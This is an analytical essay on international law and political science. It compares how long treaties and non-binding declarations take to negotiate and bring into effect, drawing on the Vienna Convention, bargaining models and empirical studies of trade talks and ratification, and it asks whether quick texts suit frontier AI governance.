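# Negotiation speed and contracting costs: why states choose declarations over treaties, and whether quick texts suit frontier AI

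## What has to happen before a treaty or a declaration takes effect?

States can record an agreement in a treaty, which binds its parties under international law, or in a declaration, which they endorse without taking on legal obligations. A treaty usually needs national approval, called ratification, after negotiations end, and this step can add years. A declaration takes effect as soon as states adopt it. People often argue that declarations also reduce contracting costs, meaning the time, staff, expertise and concessions needed to reach an agreement and bring it into effect. This argument is especially appealing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because companies release new models every few months and a treaty can wait far longer than that for ratifications.

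### What makes a text binding

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for making and applying other treaties, defines a treaty in Article 2 as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". States have given binding texts many names, including "convention", which is common for treaties with many parties, so the name is a poor guide to whether a text is binding. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* cites the 1992 Rio Declaration as a non-binding statement of aspirations and the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong as a treaty.

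Whether a text is legally binding depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a learned society of international lawyers, took that view and judged intention from the wording, the circumstances in which states adopted the text, and how they behaved afterwards. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) reviews the case law of the International Court of Justice and shows that the Court has come to a similar view. In the *Aegean Sea* case of 1978, the Court looked above all at the terms of a joint communiqué and the circumstances of its drafting. By 2018, when Bolivia argued that Chile had to negotiate over access to the Pacific, the Court put intention first and treated the wording, the subject and the conditions of the talks as evidence of it. It found no binding agreement, although the presidents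 of both countries had signed one of the texts at issue, the Charaña Declaration. In a dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria, however, the Court held that the Maroua Declaration was a treaty because it was a written agreement between states that traced a boundary.

Forteau's report belongs to a project of the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that helps to codify international law. In June 2026, Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions from the Commission's drafting committee in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) gives their wording. Under these conclusions, a non-binding agreement is a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. If the text states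 that it is not legally binding, that is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. The committee kept the word "normally" because another clause, such as one on settling disputes, might suggest that they meant to be bound. Drafters can therefore remove most of the doubt with one sentence, but someone with legal training still has to check the rest of the text for clauses that conflict with it.

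A non-binding text can still have legal effects. The Institut accepted that estoppel, the rule that can stop a state from going back on a position, could apply. Provisions of a declaration may also become binding later as customary law. According to the United Nations guide, this happened with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948.

Declarations are a form of soft law, as are recommendations, principles and codes of conduct. Some authors also use "soft law" for treaties with vague or unenforced duties. That broader sense is useful for studying how much agreements constrain states, but the narrower one is better for questions of speed because it separates binding from non-binding texts.

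### From mandate to entry into force

A multilateral treaty, one among several or many states, normally starts with a mandate, the formal decision to begin negotiating a text. In some organisations this decision has a clear date. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, makes it by placing an item on the agenda of its annual conference, according to the United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), a survey based on reports from 13 UN offices and 25 other organisations. The UN General Assembly often starts more tentatively, and its support for a project grows or fades at later sessions as reports come in.

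A government, a secretariat or an individual expert then has to write a first draft. Organisations start drafting at different stages. ILO staff test precise wording in a questionnaire well before the conference discusses the subject. The Hague Conference on Private International Law normally waits until the second meeting of experts, so that early wording does not close off options.

Negotiation tends to move from small groups, often of experts, to larger bodies of government representatives. Some organisations try to finish a text in one session. Others, especially on political subjects such as disarmament, hold a series of sessions and add a little to the text at each, without expecting any single session to be long enough for full agreement.

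Much of the legal checking and translation happens during the talks. Almost every treaty-making body sends its text to a drafting committee at some point to tidy and coordinate the wording. By the time of the UN review, new General Assembly treaties had six equally authentic versions, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, which could make drafting laborious, according to the review. At the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, each language group first went through its own version. Coordinators then compared the problems that affected several languages, and the full drafting committee considered the text only after that.

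States fix a treaty's content by adopting the text. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, all the states that drew it up must consent, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless the same majority chooses another rule. The text is then authenticated as definitive under Article 10, often by signature or initials. The treaty may not open for signature right away. The Hague Conference usually leaves about a year after adoption, during which its secretariat writes a full report on the negotiations for governments considering whether to join.

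Signature alone can bind a state if the negotiating states agree that it will, under Article 12. Article 13 allows the same for an exchange of notes, a pair of matching documents that governments often choose because it is quick. Ratification is therefore common in binding agreements but not always necessary. When a treaty requires it, Article 14 applies. The state signs first and consents to be bound later, usually by depositing a formal document with the depositary, the state or organisation that looks after the treaty. Between signing and ratifying, Article 18 obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

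The UN review recorded growing concern about slow ratification, which had delayed some treaties and kept others from ever entering into force. It cited several explanations from an earlier study, including objections to particular provisions, obstacles in domestic procedure, and the large number of treaties governments had to handle.

Even a state that ratifies promptly may have to wait for others. Article 24 lets each treaty set its own conditions for entry into force. If the treaty sets none and the negotiating states have agreed nothing else, all of them must consent to be bound, which would let one slow government hold up the rest. Most drafters therefore set a threshold. It can be a number of ratifications, as in the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which requires five, including at least three from the Council's own members. It can also be a share of the activity in question.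 The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) gives two examples from commodity agreements. The copper study group's terms of reference required states with at least 80 percent of trade in copper, and the jute study group's required participants with 60 percent of trade in jute. A low threshold brings a treaty into force sooner but binds fewer states at the start.

Under Article 25, states can apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless the states have agreed otherwise. The jute agreement also counted provisional application towards its threshold.

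The United Nations' *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2013) traces the wording of Article 25 to proposals by two of the Commission's rapporteurs, Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, who wrote of provisional "entry into force". The Vienna conference changed this to provisional "application". The distinction matters when measuring speed, because states may already be carrying out a treaty that is not yet formally in force.

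### What a declaration leaves out

A declaration begins much as a treaty does. A government or an organisation proposes the text, someone drafts it, delegations bargain over the wording, and a meeting adopts it. The text must still be translated if it is to appear in several languages. Ministries also have to clear it at home, and some governments have formal rules for doing so. Forteau cites Russian regulations of 2003 on drafting and signing intergovernmental acts that are not treaties, and reports that Slovenia was preparing legislation on the subject and France a handbook. The Commission's draft conclusions do not affect such procedures.

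A declaration skips nearly every step that follows a treaty's adoption. States don't ratify it or deposit documents, and it has no threshold to reach. Provisional application has no purpose because there is no wait for the declaration to take effect. Leaders may sign it, but their signatures express political support and start no legal process. A declaration also omits most of the final clauses, which are a treaty's closing articles on matters such as ratification, reservations (a state's opt-outs from particular provisions), amendment and withdrawal. Treaty negotiators have to agree on these clauses along with the substance.

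Choosing a declaration over a treaty therefore shortens the process most, and most reliably, after the text is finished. Before then, treaties and declarations go through mostly the same steps, and making the result non-binding doesn't guarantee that delegations will complete them faster.

States also use the two forms in sequence. The General Assembly has often adopted a declaration before a treaty on the same subject, as it did on racial discrimination. The United Nations review gives two reasons for this. A declaration may improve matters while work on the treaty continues, and it lets states try out principles before fixing them in a treaty.

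### Three intervals, and where the clock starts

Treaties and declarations can be compared on three intervals. The first, from mandate to adoption, covers drafting and bargaining. The second, from adoption to entry into force, covers the wait for ratifications and is zero by definition for a declaration. The third, from adoption to first action, ends when states take an identifiable step to carry out what they agreed, such as convening a new body, changing a national rule or publishing a promised report.

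That last interval is the hardest to put dates on, because people can reasonably disagree about which step counts. It is still needed, because a declaration may take effect the day it is adopted and lead to nothing for years, while states may begin to act on a treaty before it enters into force.

The measured length of a negotiation depends heavily on the starting date, as the Vienna Convention shows. The General Assembly first provided for the conference in a resolution of 5 December 1966, according to the dates the United Nations publishes with the Convention's text. Delegates met in the spring of 1968 and again in the spring of 1969, and adopted the Convention on 22 May 1969. But the Commission had been working on the law of treaties since 1950, according to the United Nations' *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention*.

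| Where the clock starts | Time to adoption on 22 May 1969 |
|---|---|
| The Commission's work, from 1950 | about 19 years |
| The resolution of 5 December 1966 | about 2 years and 5 months |
| The opening of the conference, 26 March 1968 | about 14 months |
| The two conference sessions only | about 15 weeks |

All four figures are correct, but someone could pick the first to show that treaties are slow or the last to show that they are quick. The Vienna Convention then took another ten years and eight months to enter into force, on 27 January 1980. It needed 35 ratifications first, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

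This kind of early work is common. The UN review found that negotiations sometimes begin before the formal decision to hold them, making the decision "merely an episode in those negotiations". Several organisations also carry out extensive studies before committing to a project, and experience suggested that this made them less likely to start projects that would be abandoned or drag on. Such studies may well save time overall, but because they take place before the mandate, they shorten the recorded interval whether or not they reduce the total effort. The ILO's standard procedure takes up to 30 months from its agenda decision, not counting the time needed to get the subject onto the agenda.

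Declarations are probably more exposed to this problem, because many of them have no formal mandate. Suppose a government circulates a draft in January, announces a summit in April, and ministers adopt the text at a two-day meeting in October. The declaration took nine months, six months or two days, depending on the starting point. Comparing the two days with the years a treaty took from its mandate would exaggerate the declaration's speed advantage, while comparing the nine months with the length of a treaty conference that started from a finished expert draft would understate it.

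Sometimes it is unclear whether negotiating time should count toward a treaty or a declaration. In talks on restrictive business practices under the UN's trade and development body, states put off deciding what kind of instrument they were writing. They eventually adopted a set of principles on the understanding that a treaty might replace it later. Negotiators of any such treaty would start from wording that states had already argued over, so counting only from the treaty's own mandate would leave out that earlier work.

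The most workable rule is to start timing both treaties and declarations from the mandate, since it usually leaves a dated record. If a declaration had no mandate, the nearest equivalent is the first public commitment to negotiate a text. For both, any documented preparation before that point should be a separate figure.

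## Why should a non-binding text cost less to agree?

A declaration takes effect sooner than a treaty because nobody has to ratify it, but that doesn't explain why it should also be quicker to negotiate. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) gave the best-known reasons to expect faster negotiation. He argued that governments choose informal agreements partly to avoid ratification and conspicuous national pledges, and partly to reach deals "quickly and quietly" and stay free to modify or abandon them. An informal promise is less visible and more equivocal than a treaty, which stakes a state's reputation on keeping its word, so each government should have less to lose from poor wording. Informal promises can still matter a great deal, and Lipson's example is the agreement that settled the Cuban missile crisis.

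Lipson's category is wider than declarations, however. It runs from oral deals to detailed executive agreements, which a US president can conclude without the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, count executive agreements as binding. Some of the speed Lipson had in mind may therefore come from a shorter domestic approval process rather than from making the agreement non-binding.

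In 2000 the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal recast the argument in terms of contracting costs. They measured how soft a text is on three scales: how strongly it obliges states, how precise its wording is, and how much authority it delegates to a court or other third party. A text that ranks at the top of all three is hard to negotiate, so states often settle for less. Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, draws on this work and Lipson's to list the drawbacks of treaty-making for governments, including the expense of negotiating and ratifying, slowness, unwanted publicity, and inflexibility when the future is uncertain.

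This is the broader sense of soft law, which includes vague treaties. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, doubts that the category is useful. He notes that negotiators rarely if ever call their own texts soft law, and that analysts apply the label afterwards. Wording and monitoring vary by degree, but in his view a text is either legally binding or it isn't. He points out that courts are unlikely to enforce many constitutional rules, yet nobody calls those rules soft. His objection matters for costs because a saving credited to "soft law" could come from loose wording or thin content, which a treaty can also have. Finding the source of a saving therefore requires examining each cost separately.

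### Wording and unlikely events

Precise drafting takes time and expertise because someone has to define each term, and delegations can object to each definition. Verdier describes two reasons for leaving a text imprecise. Negotiators may use ambiguity on purpose to get past a dispute, which may return later. They may also leave gaps because nobody can foresee every situation, and writing a clause for each one would take more effort than it is worth.

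Verdier's example is the Proliferation Security Initiative, a statement urging states to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. John Bolton, then a senior US official, said there were "essentially an infinite number of potential circumstances and variations and permutations" in which states might do so. With hindsight, Verdier thinks the participants were clear about some cases, such as shipments to North Korea. They left others undefined, including whether a state could board a ship flying another country's flag on the high seas.

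Treaty drafters could have left the same gaps. Legal form probably affects drafting effort indirectly, by changing how much a mistake matters. If a state faces milder consequences for breaking a declaration than for breaking a treaty, a clause that turns out badly also does less harm, and governments have less reason to work at getting it right in advance. It is reasonable to expect this as a tendency, but a government that thinks others will quote a declaration back at it for years will still argue over the wording.

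### Lawyers and legislatures

The saving on legal review is easier to see. In the United States, officials need authority under the State Department's Circular 175 procedure to conclude a binding agreement. The procedure prevents duplicated work and gives other agencies a say, but Guzman and Meyer accept that it adds cost and delay. Lower-ranking specialists can often agree a non-binding text without it, as competition regulators do when they sign memoranda of understanding on sharing information. But regulators promise very little in these memoranda, and Guzman and Meyer doubt that the burden of routine clearance determines the legal form of high-stakes agreements. If they are right, the saving is most likely to lead states to choose a non-binding text where a treaty would have achieved least.

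They also think scholars have exaggerated the burden of domestic approval. Authoritarian governments seldom face an independent legislature, and in Westminster systems the executive normally controls parliament, so approval tends to be a formality. Some treaties have sat with the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee for decades, but even a US president can choose between a Senate vote, a simple majority in both houses of Congress, and an executive agreement, which needs no vote and by law only has to be reported to Congress within 60 days.

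This is a good reply to the claim that ratification is slow everywhere. It is weaker for a treaty with many parties, which may not enter into force until the slower ones ratify. The time a declaration saves therefore depends on which ratifications the treaty would have needed.

### Holding out for better terms

These costs don't include the time delegations spend refusing each other's terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modeled that delay. Two states want to cooperate but must first choose between two deals, x and y, each a number from 0 to 1. State 1 receives the chosen number each year, and state 2 receives 1 minus that number. x is larger, so state 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y, but both prefer either deal to no deal.

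The states then wait for each other to give in, which game theorists call a war of attrition. State 1 loses c₁ and state 2 loses c₂ for each year without an agreement, and whichever concedes first accepts the other's preferred deal.

Once the two states agree and start cooperating, each is tempted to cheat. A state that breaks the deal gains for a while, until the other notices and stops cooperating for good. This threat deters both if cheating would be detected quickly and gain them little, the end of cooperation would hurt them, and they care enough about the future.

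A state with a low discount rate, r, values next year's benefits almost as much as this year's. Winning the argument is worth x − y in every year of cooperation, so it is worth (x − y)/r today. If r falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, that value doubles. A low rate also reduces the loss from waiting, because conceding today is then hardly better than conceding tomorrow. Both effects encourage the states to hold out, although valuing the future also makes a deal enforceable once they reach it.

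Fearon solves for the equilibria in which delay can occur. Each state must be indifferent at every moment between conceding and waiting a little longer, which fixes the chance that the other gives in. If the states don't settle at once, the average wait in years is:

(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In his worked case, x is 1, y is 0 and both yearly costs are 5. The worse deal is worth 5 a year more than no agreement and the better deal 6, a gain 20 percent larger. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time in the slowest equilibrium. The other rows below apply the same formula to different discount rates.

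| Discount rate | Average wait | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6 months | 86 percent |
| 10 percent (Fearon's case) | 1 year | 63 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 years | 39 percent |
| 2 percent | 5 years | 18 percent |

The result also holds when the gains from cooperation end on a fixed date. The sooner they end, the faster the states settle on average, because long bargaining would use up the time in which the deal is worth having. Fearon contrasts central banks, which quickly agree to prop up a currency together, with Russia and Japan, whose dispute over the Kuril Islands has lasted for decades. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in 1967, just before the US executive's authority to negotiate ran out. Fearon argues that governments bargain so hard over trade rules because they expect the rules to hold.

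He offers these cases as illustrations, and admits that discount rates are hard to compare across disputes. The model also allows only two possible deals. When states can freely propose compromises, bargaining theory is consistent with anything from immediate agreement to very long delay. When many states negotiate, the others may go ahead without a country that holds out too long, which should shorten the talks. But complexity alone can lengthen them, even when no country is holding out.

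Fearon compares agreements by how long they will last and how well states can enforce them, not by legal form, so applying his model to the choice between treaties and declarations is an inference. If states expect a declaration to constrain them less than a treaty would, or for a shorter time, they have less to gain from winning each disputed clause and should stop arguing sooner. The inference fails when governments expect a declaration to supply the wording of a later treaty or to become customary law, because they would then be bargaining over terms that could bind them for a long time.

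The model also suggests that states may agree quickly because they expect to be unable to enforce either deal, and so have no reason to bargain seriously. A government that doesn't intend to comply can concede everything on the first day. Fearon expects such situations to produce no talks, talks about how to make enforcement possible, or vague commitments made for political purposes. We therefore can't tell from a short negotiation alone whether delegations saved time on a deal they will keep or saw nothing worth arguing about.

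States can also trade legal form for content. Guzman and Meyer, like Raustiala, expect a state that gives up binding status to get stronger substantive commitments in return. Delegations would then have more to argue over, and negotiating the substance could take up some of the time they had saved on form.

### Paying later instead

In Abbott and Snidal's account, binding, precise rules with a third party to interpret them take more effort to agree at first, but they can also make later dealings easier. States argue less about what they agreed, have a settled way to resolve remaining disputes, and need to renegotiate less often.

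In Verdier's model, the losses from an imprecise agreement build up as two countries face a stream of situations. In each one, they do best together if one takes a favourable role and gains f while the other takes an unfavourable role and loses b. Their agreement clearly assigns the roles in a share α of these situations. In the rest, both countries claim the favourable role and neither gains anything. If b is the same for both, their joint gain averages α × (f − b) per situation. With made-up values of 5 for f and 1 for b, a text that covers 90 percent of situations yields an average of 3.6, while one that covers half yields 2. A court or committee could assign the roles in unclear cases later, but the states would first have to agree to give it that power.

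Suppose that a treaty costs 10 units to negotiate and bring into effect, then 1 unit a year in disputes and renegotiation, and that a declaration on the same subject costs 2 units at the start and 3 a year afterwards.

| Years in use | Treaty, total cost | Declaration, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 32 |

The total costs are equal after four years. On these figures, a text that will be out of date in two years should be a declaration, and one meant to last ten should be a treaty. The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If the declaration costs 2 units a year instead of 3, perhaps because states can revise it easily, the totals are equal only after eight years. If the yearly cost stays at 3 but the declaration costs 6 units to negotiate instead of 2, they are equal after two years. Raustiala gives some reason to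 take the higher negotiating cost seriously, since he considers that multilateral declarations involve too much negotiating effort and political risk to be mere talk.

The example also leaves out a benefit of the treaty's 10 units besides fewer disputes. As Verdier points out, a government that consults its agencies and wins over its legislature shows its partners that it probably means to comply. A declaration skips that work, so partners don't get that evidence. Verdier argues that agreements made with little effort can still work when a country can leave a partner that cheats and cooperate with someone else. That fits a bilateral arrangement much better than a global problem, where there may be no substitute partner.

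### Reasons other than cost

Guzman and Meyer give four explanations for soft law, and only the one they call least significant involves less burdensome procedures. It covers coordination problems, where states gain nothing by departing from a rule once they have settled on it. Their example is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, through which 27 members harmonise ship inspections. A treaty would add little compliance there, so a small saving in bureaucracy can be enough for states to choose a non-binding text.

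Their loss avoidance theory concerns what happens when someone breaks the agreement. A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other firm. A state that breaks a treaty mostly loses reputation, and its partner gains nothing from that loss. If Russia broke an arms control agreement with the United States, governments everywhere would trust Russia less, but the United States would be no better off. Because breaking a treaty does more damage than breaking a declaration, treaties prevent some violations but make the rest more harmful to the parties as a whole. States should prefer a declaration when that extra harm outweighs the benefit of preventing some violations.

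The delegation theory applies when states doubt that today's rule will suit them later. If departing from a rule carries only a light penalty, a state can abandon an outdated rule and push other states towards a replacement without a formal renegotiation. The light penalty also makes cheating easier, so states have to judge which kind of departure is more likely. The remaining explanation covers how tribunals and international organisations interpret binding rules, and it has little to do with declarations because states don't negotiate those interpretations.

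Loss avoidance and delegation would both give states reasons to choose a declaration even if it took as long to negotiate as a treaty. A government's preference for a non-binding text therefore does not show that the text took less time or effort to agree.

### Does the cost argument predict too much soft law?

If declarations took less time and effort to agree and were otherwise just as good, states would rarely use treaties. Yet the United Nations database held more than 50,000 treaties by July 2005, according to Raustiala, who thinks binding agreements are more common than non-binding ones. Lipson calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation. Both could be right, since Lipson includes oral deals. Nobody can settle the question by counting, because states have to register treaties with the United Nations but not declarations, and the large datasets consist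 almost entirely of treaties.

Raustiala found that the ILO had sponsored more than 200 non-binding texts and about the same number of treaties. This seems to be weak support for the idea that contracting costs determine which form states choose. However, the ILO often adopts a non-binding recommendation to accompany a treaty, so the two aren't always alternatives.

Raustiala attributes the popularity of treaties to domestic politics. Groups that want international action usually demand a binding text because they believe it will change more. Their opponents generally want no agreement at all, so a declaration is hardly anyone's first choice. Guzman and Meyer are sceptical because many of these groups lobby on one agreement after another, and should have noticed by now if declarations sometimes served them better.

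Guzman gave a different reply in *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?*, on the blog Opinio Juris. He wasn't sure that the shortage of soft law was real. But he suggested that if states do prefer a vague treaty, such as the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, to a declaration with exact obligations, they would seem to rather strengthen a commitment by making it binding than by making it precise. He admitted that he couldn't say why. If he is right, states find precision harder to accept than binding status, which is nearly the reverse of the usual argument for declarations.

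Private companies are another awkward comparison. They also pay for lawyers and long negotiations, yet Guzman and Meyer observe that large firms rarely leave an important final deal unenforceable. They would be surprised to see General Motors do so with a major supplier. Companies probably differ from states because courts can award damages when a contract is broken, while treaties usually have much weaker enforcement. States therefore gain less from a binding text and may do without one for even a modest saving.

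Direct tests are scarce. Koremenos (2011) observed that few authors had examined informality in international institutions. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, wrote about informal organisations rather than texts and found that scholars mostly explained them by the benefits they offer states. Such explanations can show why a choice would make sense without showing that states made it for that reason.

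The forms states choose for different subjects suggest that contracting costs are one consideration among several. Raustiala's examples of non-binding agreements include the Basel Accord on bank capital and the Plaza Accord on exchange rates, while arms control agreements are nearly always treaties, except those on exports. Arms talks can be extremely slow, so a government concerned mainly with contracting costs should have favoured declarations. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, stuck largely on inspections. They settled for a limited ban that needed no inspectors on the ground, but still made it a treaty.

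## How long do treaties take, and what lengthens the talks?

Regional trade agreements take a little over two years to negotiate on average. Multilateral treaties on other subjects typically wait two to four years after negotiations end for enough ratifications. These figures come from different samples, and the true times are probably longer because both leave out most failures. Researchers have studied trade agreements far more than treaties on any other subject, and have hardly timed declarations at all.

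### What slows trade talks

Trade suits this kind of research because governments announce their talks in public, report the results to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and sign enough agreements for statistical comparison. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Such agreements cover a limited group of countries, often only two, which need not be neighbours. They searched news archives for the day governments announced that they would hold talks and the day they reached a deal, and found an average gap of 28 months. Reaching a final text took somewhat longer, because lawyers still had to turn the political deal into a contract, and signature often came weeks or months later.

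To explain why some talks took longer than others, Moser and Rose used a hazard model, a method common in medical research on survival. It estimates the chance that talks still under way will end in a given month:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the chance that talks end in month t if they have lasted that long. The baseline, h₀(t), can rise or fall as talks go on. Each x is a characteristic of the negotiation, such as the number of partners, and its β determines how much it raises or lowers the baseline. A negative β means a smaller chance of a deal each month, and so longer talks. For example, talks last 25 months on average if the chance is always 4 percent, and 50 months if it is always 2 percent.

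Four characteristics made a consistent difference. The percentages below follow from the estimated coefficients.

| Characteristic | Coefficient (β) | Chance of a deal in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many partners | −0.642 | 36 percent lower |
| Partners from more than one region | −0.687 | 50 percent lower |
| Twice as much trade relative to GDP | 0.585 | 50 percent higher |
| Twice the income per person | 0.245 | 19 percent higher |

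The first two effects are statistically stronger than the rest. Together they imply that, other things being equal, ten countries from several regions are less than a fifth as likely as two neighbours to reach a deal in any given month. The partners' population, the income gaps between them and the participation of the United States or the European Union made no measurable difference.

Moser and Rose asked what these results meant for global trade talks, which have become much longer since the 1940s. Their list of rounds under the WTO and its predecessor includes the following.

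| Round | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1947 | 23 | 6 months |
| Torquay, 1950–51 | 38 | 7 months |
| Dillon, 1960–62 | 26 | 22 months |
| Kennedy, 1964–67 | 62 | 37 months |
| Tokyo, 1973–79 | 102 | 74 months |
| Uruguay, 1986–94 | 123 | 91 months |

They link the increasing length of the rounds to the growing number of participants. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Dillon Round, with 26 participants, took three times as long as Torquay, with 38. Later rounds also covered more and harder subjects, including services and patents, and there are too few rounds to separate the effect of those subjects from that of more participants.

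### How long a deal lasts and how far it goes

There is less evidence on other subjects. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, found systematic work "seriously lacking" and built a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements in several fields, recording how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter.

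An organisation with a specialist staff can offer a well-prepared draft, which may explain the shorter talks. If so, some of the time saved in the talks may have gone into staff work before they began. Governments may be less willing to start from a text they didn't write when the subject is security, though this is a guess.

Talks also tend to take longer when the commitment is meant to last. Fearon's bargaining model predicts that states will hold out longer over a deal they expect to last. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Talks on agreements without an end date took twice as long as talks on agreements that had one or were short-term for some other reason. Negotiators who want a quick treaty could therefore include an expiry date, which would make the agreement less durable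 but keep it binding. How much time this would save is uncertain, because states may tend to put end dates on agreements they would have settled quickly anyway.

Ambition can also slow talks. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) reports that Mölders linked the length of trade talks to the depth of the commitments, and that Baccini linked it to concerns about implementation. Mölders studied 107 trade agreements and found that democracies concluded them faster than other governments. Lechner and Wüthrich argue that this advantage shrinks when an agreement goes well beyond what a country has promised before, because voters can't easily predict the effects. Their government therefore asks for exceptions, which take time to negotiate. In the talks on the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, Canada insisted on keeping some freedom to screen large foreign investments, and this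 was one of the points still in dispute near the end.

Moser and Rose found that including services as well as goods had no effect on the length of talks, but they recorded only whether an agreement covered services, so a token chapter counted the same as a demanding one.

### The talks that researchers miss

Moser and Rose included only signed agreements, which leaves out every negotiation that governments abandoned. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, included failed talks too. She used press releases, news reports, archived government websites and leaked cables to trace every attempt by the United States and Canada to negotiate a trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. She counted an attempt as a failure if the parties had not met for at least 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the next 12.

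| Outcome | Attempts | Average number of parties | Average length of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful or still active | 37 | 3 | 21.8 months |
| Failed | 31 | 10 | 36.6 months |
| All | 68 | 6 | 28.6 months |

Almost half of the attempts failed, and those talks had lasted much longer than the successful ones. Canada negotiated with four Central American countries for 113 months and 12 rounds before it gave up and pursued an agreement with Honduras alone. A researcher who looked only at the first row would conclude that talks take less than two years. The overall average is also flawed because it includes talks that never reached a deal. A hazard model can correctly treat a negotiation that failed after three years as three years without a deal, but only if someone has recorded it.

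Konken's sample covers two rich countries with good records, and she counts agreements involving both of them twice. The share of failures may well be different elsewhere. But studies of completed treaties almost certainly understate how long governments spend trying to make them.

She also found that attempts usually collapsed during the talks and rarely at ratification. The two sides' aims may have been incompatible, or negotiators may have stopped because they expected their legislature to reject the agreement. In the second case, the need for ratification would also affect how long negotiations last, and ratification dates alone would not show the full delay.

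None of these studies estimates how choosing a declaration instead of a treaty affects the length of talks. That would require a sample of both, on similar subjects and with similar numbers of states, including drafts that governments abandoned. Abandoned declarations are probably even harder to find than abandoned treaties, because a government can often drop one without announcing it. Comparing only completed declarations with all attempted treaties would make declarations look quicker than they are.

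### The wait for ratifications

Knowledge Ecology International, an intellectual property advocacy group, compiled a table of 50 agreements, listing the date of each, the date it entered into force and the number of ratifications it needed. The 29 intellectual property treaties took a median of 3.56 years to enter into force, compared with 1.86 years for the 21 others, which covered subjects from climate change to children's rights.

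For one treaty in the second group, the ban on anti-personnel mines, the table wrongly gives the date of entry into force as March 2009 instead of March 1999. Correcting this lowers the group's median only slightly, to 1.81 years, but cuts its mean from 3.42 years to about 2.9. The medians also leave out treaties that had not entered into force. One of these, a 2005 convention on agreements about which court hears a dispute, needed only two ratifications but was still not in force seven years later.

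In KEI's table, the intellectual property treaties waited longer to enter into force than the others, even though they needed fewer ratifications (a median of 5, compared with 20).

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child, 1989 | 20 | 9 months |
| Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992 | 50 | 1 year and 10 months |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, 1966 | 35 | 9 years |
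| Vienna Agreement on classifying the images in trademarks, 1973 | 5 | 12 years |

A higher threshold delays any given treaty, but across different treaties the number of states that want to join matters as well. Suppose that N states are interested, that k of them must ratify, and that each takes eight years on average, with the same chance of ratifying in any year. The average wait in years is then:

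8 × [1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − k + 1)]

| Interested states (N) | Ratifications needed (k) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 5 | 2½ months |
| 190 | 50 | 2 years and 5 months |
| 20 | 5 | 2 years and 3 months |
| 20 | 15 | 10½ years |

The eight-year figure is invented, and real governments often act together or wait for one another. But the example shows how a treaty that needs 5 ratifications from a small group can take about as long to enter into force as one that needs 50 from the whole world. A low threshold helps most when many governments are keen to join. Few may be keen to join a treaty on a specialised subject, and legislatures may put it behind more urgent business.

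In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) took 61 environmental treaties from the two decades after 1972 and calculated how long each of 31 European parties took, on average, from a treaty's adoption until it entered into force for that party. The overall average was 4.16 years, and individual averages ranged from 3 to about 6.5 years. These averages aren't comparable with KEI's medians, because a country that joins late raises Korula's average without delaying the treaty for anyone else.

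The subject made a large difference. Treaties on the atmosphere, including those protecting the ozone layer, took 2.5 years, while treaties on river and sea pollution took 5.2 years. Korula suggests that media coverage, scientists and campaigners sped up the atmospheric treaties. Countries where more people were very worried about climate change also tended to ratify sooner, but the opinion data cover only 14 countries and the European Community, so this is weak evidence that public worry was a cause.

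In her comparison of political systems, Eastern European states averaged 4.13 years and members of the European Community 4.25, a difference that is not statistically significant. Guzman and Meyer reasoned that approval is a formality where the legislature isn't independent, but these figures suggest that it can still be slow. Korula speculates that rival parts of the bureaucracy caused delays.

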